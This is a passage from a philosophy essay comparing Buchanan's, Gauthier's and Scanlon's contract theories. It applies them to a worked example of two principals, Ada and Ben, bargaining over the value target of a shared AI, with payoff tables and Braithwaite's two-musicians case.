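### Ada and Ben after the raids

Suppose Ben raids Ada's computing power and Ada spends money on guarding it. Once neither can do better by changing tactics, Ada has −20 and Ben has 20. (Ben had 40 in the earlier example, which ignored his losses from getting past her guards.) Calling off the raids would return both to 0. Ben would refuse that because he already has 20, so Ada has to offer him something more. With a shared AI, she can offer to let its value target lean further towards his aims.

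Every point on the frontier from (0,100) to (90,20) leaves both parties better off than the raids do. Buchanan shows that such points exist but doesn't say which one the parties would choose. We can work out which one they would choose if they applied Gauthier's rule from Buchanan's starting point.

The most that Ada can claim is now 90, because Ben will not accept less than 20. Ben can still claim 100. Ada's possible gain is therefore 90 − (−20) = 110, and Ben's is 100 − 20 = 80. If each gets the same share t of the possible gain, Ada ends up with −20 + 110t and Ben with 20 + 80t. On the part of the frontier where Ben gets 200 − 2a, this gives

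20 + 80t = 200 − 2(−20 + 110t),

so t = 11/15. Ada gets about 60.7 and Ben about 78.7, and each concedes about 27 percent. Compared with a start at (0,0), the raids have earned Ben 12 points and cost Ada 6, even though he stops raiding once they agree.

| Starting point (Ada, Ben) | Most Ada can claim | Gauthier's rule | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | (66.7, 66.7) | (60, 80) |
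| (−20, 20) | 90 | (60.7, 78.7) | (60, 80) |
| (−60, 60) | 70 | (33.6, 88.8) | (30, 90) |

As in the earlier example of theft, the Nash solution stays at (60,80) in the second row only because the frontier has a corner there. Along the frontier, Ben loses one third of a point for each point Ada gains before the corner, and two points for each point she gains after it. The product of gains is largest at the corner as long as Ben's gain divided by Ada's is between one third and two. This ratio is 80/60 without the raids and 60/80 with them. If the raids raise Ben's starting point and lower Ada's by more than 45 points each, the ratio falls below one third and the solution moves in Ben's favour. Without a corner, even mild raids would move the solution. On a straight frontier from (0,100) to (100,0), raids that put the starting point at (−20,20) would move it from (50,50) to (30,70).

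### When strength shifts

Ben's advantage may not last. In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan argues that the natural equilibrium remains "underneath" any constitution, so a change in people's relative strength can lead them to renegotiate its terms.

In Buchanan's example, two people, A and B, would have 10 and 2 units in anarchy. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, leaving them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now give them 6 each. B would then lose only one unit if the contract collapsed, while A would lose nine. To make the contract more secure, A may accept a new division of 13 and 9. If they instead made a new contract from 6 each and again gained 5, both would have 11, so A gives up only half the difference between 15 and 11.

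Buchanan expects people to obey inherited rules more readily if the rules give them roughly what they could get by renegotiating, which he calls their "renegotiation expectations". He uses this idea to explain, rather cynically, why the children of rich families so often campaign for social justice. Inherited wealth would be hard to keep in anarchy, so its owners have reason to give some up while the rules still protect the rest. Skilled people have less to fear from anarchy, since many of their abilities would still be useful.

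The same could happen to Ada and Ben. Suppose that after they settle on (60.7, 78.7), Ada makes her computing power so secure that raiding it would no longer be worthwhile. A new bargain would start from (0,0), and Gauthier's rule would give (66.7, 66.7). Ben might offer her part of the difference to keep her in the agreement. But if he were sure someone would enforce the old terms against her, he would have no reason to offer anything. Buchanan recognizes that people who control the government may likewise think their advantages are safe and refuse to renegotiate, which he says invites disorder or revolution.

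### Rules chosen under uncertainty

Buchanan's earlier work pointed towards more impartial rules. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which he wrote with the economist Gordon Tullock, takes people's basic rights as settled and examines what voting rules they would choose for collective decisions.

Each person weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do to her against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when she can veto everything. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity because each person can hold out for a better deal. She prefers the rule that minimizes the total of the two. This rule will vary with the type of decision, and Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority.

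Buchanan and Tullock assume unanimity for the choice of the rules themselves, so people can agree unanimously that some later decisions won't need to be unanimous. A proposal can win unanimous support without benefiting everyone directly. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they use the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the houses nearby. If the harm is greater than the cost of filtering the smoke, the residents can pay the owner to install a filter, and everyone can agree.

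Buchanan and Tullock argue that self-interested people would agree on fair rules because nobody knows which side of later disputes they will be on. Someone who expects to be sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority has reason to choose rules that work well for an average member. Players can agree on the rules of a card game for the same reason, as long as nobody has seen the cards. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, quote Buchanan's later remark that long-lasting rules put people behind a partial "veil of uncertainty". This veil is thinner than Rawls's because the parties know who they are now, though they cannot tell how the rules will affect them over many years.

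Uncertainty does not restrain a party that expects to remain dominant. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis "has little relevance" for societies with sharp, lasting divisions in which one group is clearly dominant. Buchanan meant *The Limits of Liberty* to cover such cases. In his foreword to it, the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt calls the book logically prior to Buchanan and Tullock's earlier one, because it describes the situation from which constitutional politics has to begin.

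Relying on uncertain people to agree may also be a problem. Schaefer (2020), in *Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity*, formally models parties who maximize expected utility, must agree unanimously, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Schaefer concludes that contractarian arguments that fit this model fail to justify their conclusions, and that other contractarians need to say which of its assumptions they reject.

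The effect of uncertainty on Ada and Ben depends on how long their agreement will last. Ben knows that he is the successful raider today. But if the rules will govern the AI for twenty years, and he cannot tell whether he or Ada will have better security by then, he has some reason to accept a rule that ignores raiding ability. He has no such reason if he expects to keep his lead.

### What a constitution for a shared AI would fix

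Buchanan distinguishes the constitutional contract, which sets people's rights and the rules for joint decisions, from the postconstitutional contracts that people make under those rules. The constitutional contract has four parts. For a shared AI, they might look like this:

- Limits on behaviour: no principal may raid another's computing power or secretly retrain the AI.
- Rights: who counts as a principal, how much of the AI's running time each controls, and what each may use it for alone.
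- Enforcement: who checks for violations, and what powers they have.
- Rules for joint decisions: what the principals may decide together, how many of them must agree, and how they divide the costs.

Later bargains would cover matters such as which project gets priority this month, how the AI should handle a new kind of request, and whether Ada may swap some of her running time for Ben's support on something else. Each stage would determine part of the value target. The constitution would specify what the AI must never do to any principal and how the principals may change its goals, while later bargains would set the goals.

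The reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* suggests that ten principals should require near-unanimity for changes to their rights, because a bad decision could seriously harm any of them. They could accept a lower threshold for routine tasks, since otherwise any one of them could hold up the work. Ada and Ben don't have this option because, with only two principals, any rule short of unanimity would let one act without the other.

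The parties may also trade one part of the constitution for another. Buchanan describes a person who gains so little from disarmament that he hesitates to sign. He might agree, even without a direct transfer, if the contract also says that progressive income taxes will pay for public goods. Ben might likewise accept a smaller share of the running time in exchange for voting rules that favour him. Judging the fairness of a proposed AI constitution one clause at a time would therefore be misleading.

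### A coerced start and the right to leave

If all the parties must consent to a change, those who gained their position by force can block it. Slavery is the hardest case, because the slave contract gives slaveowners rights over their slaves, and Buchanan requires every rights-holder to agree to constitutional changes. Meadowcroft argues that this gives slaveowners a veto over abolition. Buchanan did allow reformers to ignore unreasonable people who block an improvement that takes nothing from them, but abolition would take something from slaveowners. Buchanan's coauthor Roger Congleton suggested that if even slavery is compatible with the theory, no social arrangement would seem to count as illegitimate.

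Buchanan can be defended as explaining institutions, not approving of them. He described slavery as a plain violation of fairness. On this reading, the political theorist Carole Pateman's objection that a contract between unequal parties produces "a society of masters and slaves" repeats his own finding that unequal starting points lead to unequal terms. This defence works for his account of how institutions arise, but he also uses agreement as a standard of value. As Lemieux notes, he defines the good as whatever "emerges from agreement among free men". To apply that definition, he would need a way to tell whether the people who agreed were free.

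Munger and Vanberg offer a different defence. They take seriously the complaint that a unanimity or supermajority rule favours whatever already exists. Suppose five principals need a two-thirds majority to change a rule. If three want the change and two don't, the rule stays, and it would still stay if all five switched sides. Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who wants to override the objectors needs a measure of legitimacy that doesn't depend on agreement. Buchanan doubted that anyone had one, and asked who would impose the change and by what right.

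Buchanan insists that reformers actually compensate the people who object, because he thinks only a person's real consent shows that she is better off. Britain paid slaveowners when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, which arguably avoided a war like the American one. The money also made many slaveowners' families richer, and some of that wealth survives today. Compensation may be the least bad option where the only alternative is bloodshed, but it rewards the original violence.

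Gauthier objected that slaves would leave if their masters removed the chains. Buchanan answered in 1988 that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with an alternative the person really has. A slave who could not survive alone has no such alternative, and neither does a captured slave, because the master would stop them from leaving. This is the weakest of the replies, because it implies that the more completely a captor removes someone's alternatives, the less reason we have to call the result coercion. We can still compare the slave's situation with what it would have been if the master had never existed, as the Lockean proviso does.

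Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit, so that we would ask whether people would stay in any given arrangement if they could leave. The idea comes from Robert Nozick and from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who pictures a liberal society as an archipelago of communities that people may leave. Buchanan valued exit and favoured federal systems partly because they make it easier. But he refused to assume a right of exit before any agreement, since that would impose an outside value on the parties. He also pointed out that people in a majoritarian democracy cannot easily escape its taxes.

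Meadowcroft answers that a right of exit follows from Buchanan's own view that people can imagine a different life and choose to pursue it. People also respect one another's claims without any formal contract, for example when they queue in a shop. This argument doesn't help Ada much, because Ben lacks the habit of respecting claims.

It also matters whether a person needs others' permission to leave. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, in which any group whose members all agree may act, from collective unanimity, in which everyone in the political community must authorize an action, and places Buchanan and Tullock on the collective side. Ada could leave Ben and share an AI with someone else under individual unanimity, but she would need his consent under collective unanimity.

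Even then, a right to leave the agreement would only return Ada to −20, because Ben could start raiding again. The right would help her only if it let her take her computing power with her and protected that power afterwards. That would move the starting point to (0,0) and the result under Gauthier's rule to (66.7, 66.7), just as the proviso does. Buchanan could fairly object that such a right assumes a norm Ben never agreed to. The parties would also need to settle whether someone who leaves may take a copy of the AI, since a copy could be worth much more than 0.

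## Scanlon: principles no one could reasonably reject

Gauthier and Buchanan disagree about where bargaining should start, but in both theories a party agrees because of what it stands to gain. T. M. Scanlon's parties also want principles that they can justify to one another. Scanlon first presented the theory in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

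The theory covers only the part of morality concerned with what we owe to each other. As Scanlon (2025) explains in *Morality and Responsibility*, he came to think that some moral faults, such as failing to develop one's talents, fall outside it. He also somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", which he says in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (October 2025) wrongly suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement therefore has little force against Scanlon, who doesn't claim that anyone is bound by having agreed.

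### The formula, part by part

Under Scanlon's 1998 formula, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism).

For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. He tests principles instead of single acts because a permission can matter much more than any one use of it. Small burdens add up when many people impose them on the same person, or when a duty repeatedly falls on the same helper, such as someone who lives beside a pond where children play unsupervised. People also want assurance about how others will act. If a shared AI read Ada's private messages once, it might do her no harm, but a principle allowing it to read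 them whenever this seemed useful would leave her no privacy she could count on.

Many principles are only what Scanlon calls schemas. Under the principle about promises, giving someone an assurance is normally a conclusive reason to do as you said. Promises would be worthless if the principle allowed an exception whenever breaking one did slightly more good, but a stranger in desperate need could object if it allowed none. So there is an exception for serious need, though Scanlon doesn't think anyone can state in advance how serious the need must be.

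"Informed" excludes agreement based on superstition or on false beliefs about an act's consequences, even if those beliefs were reasonable. "Unforced" excludes coercion and pressure from a weak bargaining position.

Each party looks for principles that the others could not reasonably reject "insofar as they too have this aim" (Scanlon's 1998 wording, quoted in Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?*). A person who wanted only to do well for herself might have good reason to reject any principle that burdened her. Once she is looking for terms that everyone can live with, she has to drop her objection if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Scanlon gives this aim only to the parties in the test. People who have no interest in justifying themselves still have the duties that the test identifies, and other people still have duties to them.

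Cohen (2015) argues in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism* that whether a principle is reasonable to reject doesn't reduce to the question Rawls's parties ask, which is what would best advance their own good.

### Why it is not a bargain

After Ben's raids, Ada would do well to sign an agreement worth 60.7 to her, because without one she has −20. Her weak position gives her a reason to sign. It does not make it unreasonable for her to reject a principle that lets raiders keep part of what raiding wins them. The 1982 chapter rules out such pressure explicitly, including the case where some parties get better terms because they can hold out longer. (Whether bargaining power should ever count is a wider dispute.)

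Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, instead of what they could reasonably accept, for a related reason that he credits to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a principle imposes severe, avoidable hardships on a few self-sacrificing people, who accept them for the general good. It isn't unreasonable for them to accept, but it wouldn't have been unreasonable to refuse either, and that is enough to put the principle in doubt. A test of reasonable acceptance would let an AI's designers put the burdens on the most generous principal. Gauthier dealt with a similar problem by excluding Ben's fondness for Ada from the bargain, whereas Scanlon can leave it in.

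He also denies that morality is basically a device for mutual protection. People's desire for protection does affect what they can reasonably reject. But people with no wish to justify themselves to others could want protection too, and might try to get it by instilling that wish in everyone through mass hypnosis. For people who already have the wish, agreement is more than a means to protection.

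The 2025 paper distinguishes the two traditions in much the same way. Scanlon calls his kind of justification "interactive" because whether your reason for rejecting a principle is good enough depends on the reasons other people have for wanting it. In the theories of Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, other people's reasons matter to you only if you happen to care about those people or they may act in ways that affect you. Gaus requires that every citizen have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule, so a single citizen who thinks the needy deserve nothing can block a duty to help them. Gaus defends this requirement as a way of respecting persons, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people who need help.

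### Which reasons count

Because nobody can consult everyone a principle will affect, the test uses generic reasons, which are reasons people have because of their situation. Anyone who relies on an AI for medical care has reason to want it not to shut down without warning, and this counts against a principle allowing sudden shutdowns even if a particular patient wouldn't mind. The resulting rule also protects that patient, so the theory needs an explanation of why the rule should apply where the reason behind it is missing. Part of the explanation may be that people need rules they can rely on without knowing one another's tastes.

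The strength of a reason is different from the strength of a desire. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* traces this idea to a 1975 article in which Scanlon argued that our claims on others depend on how urgent our interests are. If they depended on how much we want something, people with expensive tastes, or people who attach "inordinate importance" to minor concerns, could make excessive demands on everyone else.

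Objections must also be personal, which means they must concern what a principle does to the person objecting. Scanlon thinks that animals' pain gives us strong reasons to relieve it, but he places those reasons in another part of morality. Personal reasons can concern more than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If the rules let only a privileged racial minority walk there, everyone else can object to what the rule implies about them, even if the rule they would prefer keeps everybody off and gains them nothing.

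In the original theory, the parties then compare complaints one person at a time. In the 1982 chapter, Scanlon imagines a policy, A, that produces the highest average welfare but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off. Under another policy, E, nobody is nearly as badly off. If A's advantage consists of very slight gains to many people, none of them has a complaint against E as strong as the Losers' complaint against A. But the complaints of the worst-off don't always prevail. The Losers' complaint is weaker if their position under A is tolerable, or if E would help them only a little and impose a large loss on someone else.

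### Ada's illness and Ben's films

So far the example has given only Ada's and Ben's utilities. Suppose Ada has an illness that, without the AI, causes her five hours of severe pain a day. The more the AI attends to her readings and medication, the less pain she has. Ben wants films and games made to his taste. The AI could produce up to ten hours of them a week, and without it he would watch ordinary television.

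| Outcome (Ada, Ben) | Ada's severe pain, per day | Ben's made-to-order entertainment, per week |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| (60, 80), the Nash solution | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| (66.7, 66.7), Gauthier's rule | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| (80, 40) | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| (100, 0) | none | none |

Co-owners of an AI could divide it by Nash's rule, or they could follow a principle that puts relieving severe pain before providing entertainment. Under Nash's rule, Ada has fourteen hours of severe pain a week that the AI could have prevented. Under the pain-first principle, Ben goes without eight hours of better films. Ada could reasonably reject the Nash principle, but Ben could not reasonably reject the pain-first principle unless he has some further objection. Gauthier's rule fares little better than Nash's, since it leaves Ada with more than eleven hours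 of pain a week.

If Ada and Ben trade places while the numbers stay the same, so that Ben is ill and Ada wants the films, the frontier and the disagreement point do not change. Nash's rule therefore still gives (60,80) and Gauthier's still gives (66.7,66.7), but the result of Scanlon's test moves from (100,0) to (0,100), the other end of the frontier. The utilities cannot settle the value target on their own, because they leave out what the outcomes consist of.

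In the original case, Ben can also object that he owns half of an AI that now does nothing for him. Parfit raised a harder version of this problem. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think Grey may refuse. Parfit took Scanlon's theory to imply that he may not refuse, because White has more to lose.

Scanlon replies that Parfit counted only the effects of a single transplant. Everybody also has reason to want secure possession of their own organs. If organs had to go to whoever would benefit most, White could keep hers only until someone came along who would benefit more. This weakens her reason for wanting the principle, and Scanlon thinks it does so enough, though he allows that others may disagree. He treats the duty to rescue a drowning person differently, because the victim still benefits when everyone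 has that duty, and the burden on rescuers is fairly small.

Ada's case looks closer to the drowning. Relief from pain today is worth just as much to her even if Ben may need the AI next year, and he is giving up films, not part of his body. But his loss lasts as long as her illness does. He could probably reject a principle that let any co-owner take over the whole AI whenever she would benefit more, but it is hard to see how he could reject one limited to severe pain with no other treatment, especially if Ada paid a larger share of the running costs in return.

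To apply the test, the designers would have to know whether another treatment exists and what it costs, how bad the pain is, what else Ben could rely on, and whether either of them has made plans based on the other's assurances. They would also have to consider how the principle would work for other people who share an AI, and what to do when someone faces only a risk of harm. Data about preferences would supply little of this information.

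### Is the test circular?

*Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (Suikkanen 2005) defends Scanlon against two objections. The first is that if people can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, they must already know which acts are wrong, so they learn nothing new from the test. The second is that we already have sufficient reasons not to do what the principles forbid, so the further reasons the principles supply are unnecessary.

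The standard reply to the circularity charge is that wrongness isn't something that happens to a person. Ada can complain of pain, insult or lost control over her life, but not of wrongness, because the parties reach a verdict of wrongness only after comparing such complaints. Scanlon adds that "reasonable" is not itself a moral word, since a person can be unreasonable in denying clear evidence. It refers to what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. Moral assumptions enter when the theory specifies which considerations belong in the range and gives similar reasons equal importance. Scanlon accepts this, but he cannot allow an appeal to a right, such as Grey's right to his organs, because the theory is supposed to explain why rights matter.

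Torture is a good test of the other charge. A utilitarian will say that the suffering is reason enough not to torture anyone, and that appealing to justification adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the contractualist answer that being tortured is worse than suffering similar injuries from lightning, because another person inflicts them. The utilitarian can reply that a torturer also shows a gross lack of benevolence, so the example does not decide between the two views.

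Darwall identifies a moral assumption that the formula leaves unstated. A utilitarian in the style of Henry Sidgwick, who finds it self-evidently rational to aim at the greatest total pleasure, could say that if a principle raises the total, it is unreasonable for Ada to reject it just because it burdens her. Her argument is consistent with the words "reasonably reject". Darwall argues that the theory rules it out only by assuming that people have equal standing to demand justifications from one another. That seems right, but then the test cannot persuade someone who doubts this assumption.

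Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, objected that if "wrong" simply means "disallowed by principles no one could reasonably reject", the formula is a concealed tautology. He proposed that being disallowed in this way makes an act wrong in other senses, such as blameworthy. Scanlon had already written in 2004 that he should not have described contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility*, he says he is still struggling with how much moral content is already present in judgements about whether a reason for rejecting a principle is sufficient. If there is a lot, the theory could explain less than it first seemed to, even if it is not circular.

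### Counting people

In Scanlon's most famous example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. Waiting will not make his injury worse. In 1998 Scanlon held that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a comparable complaint.

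Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, allowed that some Harvard philosophers might rescue Jones immediately, but thought the example failed as an appeal to commonly held convictions. Most of Scanlon's critics accept his verdict on Jones but attack his method. If one boat can reach either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another, comparing the swimmers' claims one by one produces a tie. The rescuer should then, it seems, toss a coin, though most people would say that she should save the five.

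Parfit shows that the method also goes wrong when burdens are unequal. In his example, Jack and some other people are 25 and have life-shortening conditions, and their doctors must choose whom to treat.

| | Case One: Jack lives to | Case One: the others live to | Case Two: Jack lives to | Case Two: the others live to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Treatment for Jack alone | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
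| The alternative treatment | 30 | 75 | 35 | 35 |

In both cases Jack stands to gain forty years and each of the others five. If we compare single complaints, we have to treat only Jack in both cases, even if a million others could be treated instead. Parfit finds that fairly plausible in Case One if there are not too many others, and clearly false in Case Two. He argues that Case One favours Jack because, without treatment, Jack would die at 30 while the others lived to 70. In Case Two everyone is equally badly off without treatment, so Parfit thinks five years each for Jack and about seven others is better than forty years for Jack. He thinks utilitarians are right to count people but wrong to ignore how benefits are distributed. He wants Scanlon to let people object on behalf of a group, and to give stronger claims to those who are worse off.

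Parfit also attacks the restriction to personal reasons. Suppose a community chooses an energy policy that is slightly better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life a century later. The policy also affects who meets whom and has children, so the people alive then would not have existed under the alternative. Their lives are worth living, so the policy has made none of them worse off. Nobody has a personal complaint, yet the policy seems wrong. Parfit would let the parties object that the policy makes the world go worse. An AI that helped set policy over several generations would raise the same difficulty. Scanlon has kept the restriction, and objected in 2011 that dropping it would make the theory much more demanding.

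Scanlon has changed his mind about numbers, however, and now calls strict one-against-one comparison a mistake because it fails to take everyone's reasons into account. When the lone swimmer decides whether to reject a principle that favours the larger group, she has to consider all five opposing reasons. Her own reason counterbalances only one of them, so she cannot reasonably reject the principle. Several people's reasons can add up in one person's decision. For example, a father who wants to stay at work may find that his wife's need for help and his daughter's wish to play her music for him are together enough reason to go home.

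Suppose instead that a principle permits the rescuer to save a group of three and leave a group of four. A member of the four can't count her companions' reasons as her own grounds for rejecting it. But if she rejects it, her three companions also live, and their reasons balance those of the three who would die. Her own reason is then enough to reject the principle. The argument is rather convoluted for such an obvious conclusion, as Scanlon admits, but it keeps the idea that every objection belongs to a particular person.

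It also works only when the burdens are equal. Otherwise the parties need to know, for example, how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account. He now appeals to relevance to explain the transmitter room case. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, so it should schedule maintenance at a time that suits them. But Jones's pain is sufficient reason to disappoint them, which cancels the obligation and leaves no viewers' claims to add up. Scanlon concedes that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is "broadly speaking a moral question", and this makes the theory less explanatory.

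Suppose again that Ben's side consists of nine people with identical tastes. Nash's rule then selects (30,90), and Ada's pain rises from two hours a day to three and a half. On Scanlon's earlier view, the extra film-lovers make no difference. They probably make none on his present view either, since their wish for better films is hardly relevant when someone is in severe pain. But if nine other people had Ada's illness, and the AI could treat either her or them, it should treat the nine.

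### Can a machine follow it?

An AI has to do something definite, but "reasonable" has no numerical measure. Rawls had a similar worry about choosing principles without a veil of ignorance. He thought that if everyone had full information and had to agree, they could settle "only a few rather obvious cases." In the 1982 chapter, Scanlon replied that he expected less of moral argument than Rawls did. He added that Rawls also had to compare losses informally to decide where to apply the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

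In the 2025 paper, Scanlon further concedes that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, so some moral questions may have no answer. He also finds it awkward that Grey's entitlement to keep his organ seems obvious, while the balance of reasons meant to explain it does not. He replies that anyone who treats the entitlement as a basic moral fact still has to explain why White should accept it.

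Some of this looseness is harmless. Several sets of principles may pass the test, and Scanlon lets convention choose among them. Ada and Ben's AI could check Ada's readings every ten minutes or every fifteen, and make Ben's films on weekdays or at weekends, without giving anyone a serious complaint. Once a workable convention is in place, it would be wrong to ignore it just because another would have been equally good.

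Scanlon's test is harder to apply when the reasons themselves are unclear. Suppose the last hour of Ada's pain is only a mild ache. To remove it, the AI would have to move from (80,40) to (100,0), which would spare Ada seven hours of aching a week but take away four hours of Ben's films. People who all want fair terms could disagree about whether the AI should do this, and it still has to decide this evening. The designers could set a threshold for how much pain takes priority, but they couldn't derive an exact one from the test.

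A threshold may still be better than asking the AI to reason as ideal parties would. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, explains that contractualists turn to idealised agreements because actual ones never meet the conditions that morality requires. But principles that suit ideal parties may suit real people badly. Perfect deliberators might want to settle every conflict through long discussion with everyone, but real people often lack the time or the ability. Southwood explores an alternative, which is to ask what the ideal parties would advise us to do as we are. If Ada wakes in pain at three in the morning, the ideal parties would be unlikely to advise the AI to consult Ben before adjusting her medication. Southwood thinks this alternative faces serious difficulties of its own, though.

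## Is bargaining power morally arbitrary?

Scanlon's parties cannot get better terms by holding out, while Gauthier's and Buchanan's can. Contractualists often defend their side by calling bargaining power morally arbitrary, which means that it has no bearing on what people owe one another. Applied to a shared AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a party gets from a bargain depends on its fallback (its payoff at the disagreement point) and on its stakes, which are what it stands to gain or lose.
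2. Fallbacks and stakes often reflect luck, wealth or the power to harm, and these give other people no reason to accept less.
3. An AI's value target must rest on reasons that each person can accept.
4. So the fact that the principals bargained their way to a value target does not justify it.

The conclusion is modest, since a bargained target may still be a good one if other considerations support it. The second premise also covers only what often happens, so some bargaining power may reflect things that ought to count.

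### Two musicians with the same free hour

Braithwaite (1955) gave the classic illustration of the first premise in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in neighbouring flats with thin walls. Both are free for the same hour every evening and want to spend it playing. Braithwaite asked how they should divide the evenings, hoping to show that moral philosophers could give practical advice.

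The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) scales each man's payoffs from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| What happens | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |

Braithwaite assumed that both men would play if they failed to agree. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if the talks fail, which gives him a threat advantage.

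To divide the evenings, Braithwaite needed a common scale for the two men's utilities. He derived one geometrically from the four outcomes, and it makes one of Luke's units worth five-sixths of one of Matthew's. He then looked for the division at which both men gain equally compared with playing at once. If Matthew plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Luke on the rest, Luke gains 1 − t/2 and Matthew gains 1/9 + 7t/9. The gains are equal on the common scale when

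5/6 × (1 − t/2) = 1/9 + 7t/9,

so t = 26/43. Out of every 43 evenings, the trumpeter gets 26 and the pianist 17.

If their landlord now enforces silence on any evening they haven't reached an agreement about, the fallback moves from the first row of the table to the second, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

| Rule | Matthew's share if both play when talks fail | Matthew's share if neither plays when talks fail |
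|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's, with the same common scale | 60% (26 of 43) | 40% (17 of 43) |
| Gauthier's | 64% | 56% |
| Nash's | 93% | 69% |

Matthew loses evenings under every rule, and under Braithwaite's the two men exactly swap shares. The split also depends on how much each man has at stake. Luke quite enjoys listening to the trumpet, while Matthew gets little from the piano, so Luke gives up less when he loses an evening. Under Nash's and Gauthier's rules, Matthew therefore gets more than half of the evenings even when the fallback is silence.

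*The Calculus of Happiness*, a 1955 review in The Spectator, doubted that the musicians could supply such numbers, since their whims might upset the calculation the next day. But the first premise doesn't need exact numbers, only the fact that Matthew minds a breakdown less than Luke does. The premise does have exceptions, such as the corner in Ada and Ben's frontier, which kept the Nash solution at (60,80) under Ben's milder raids.

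### Rawls's reply and Barry's contrast

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls replied to Braithwaite's lecture that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He varied the case by giving Matthew drums and Luke a violin. If Matthew does not care whether Luke plays next door, he has nothing to gain from an agreement, and under bargaining theory he would get to drum every evening. Rawls concluded that the theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

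Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later and more general statement that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowment among these advantages.

This asserts the second premise with little argument. Employers and job applicants bargain from unequal positions every day, and few people would condemn every wage that results. Someone who doesn't already share Rawls's reaction to the drummer needs an explanation of what is wrong with the outcome.

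In *Theories of Justice*, the British philosopher Brian Barry distinguished two ideas of justice. One is that justice consists of the limits on self-interest that everyone gains from having. The other is that it consists of what people could accept from an impartial point of view. Barry opened the book with the example of two musicians, Matthew and Luke. If justice is mutual advantage, giving Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17 can be just, since both do better than they would by playing at the same time. If justice is impartiality, Matthew has to give Luke a reason for the extra evenings that Luke could accept as his equal, and a high tolerance for noise doesn't seem to be such a reason.

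Barry developed the second idea in *Justice as Impartiality*. According to a review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), he held that justice expresses a concern for others that does not depend on our needing them. He rejected the veil of ignorance as a way to work out what impartiality requires and instead used Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection.

In *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, Pelligra applies Barry's criticism to cases with higher stakes than a noisy evening. A worker agrees to compulsory overtime because he might lose his next contract if he refuses. A poor town accepts a polluting factory because it has no other prospect of jobs, while the company could build in dozens of other places. A tenant rents a damp, dilapidated flat because the alternative is to sleep in a car. Both sides gain in each case, but the weaker side would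 probably have got better terms if it had had a better alternative.

Wolff (1996) asked what Barry's rival models of justice are meant to do, and whether we should want to settle on just one. Mutual advantage could better explain why people follow the norms they have, while impartiality could be the better standard for judging those norms. The argument about arbitrariness concerns only the standard, so a contractarian who is only explaining behaviour can accept its conclusion.

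### What a non-coercive start leaves in place

Contractarians who want to justify a bargain can deal with the power to harm by insisting on a non-coercive baseline, as Gauthier's proviso does. This removes the worst cases, such as Ben's raids, but it does not help Pelligra's tenant, whose landlord did nothing to make her poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise argues that unequal natural abilities could bring domination back even if people bargained only with assets they had gained without dominating anyone.

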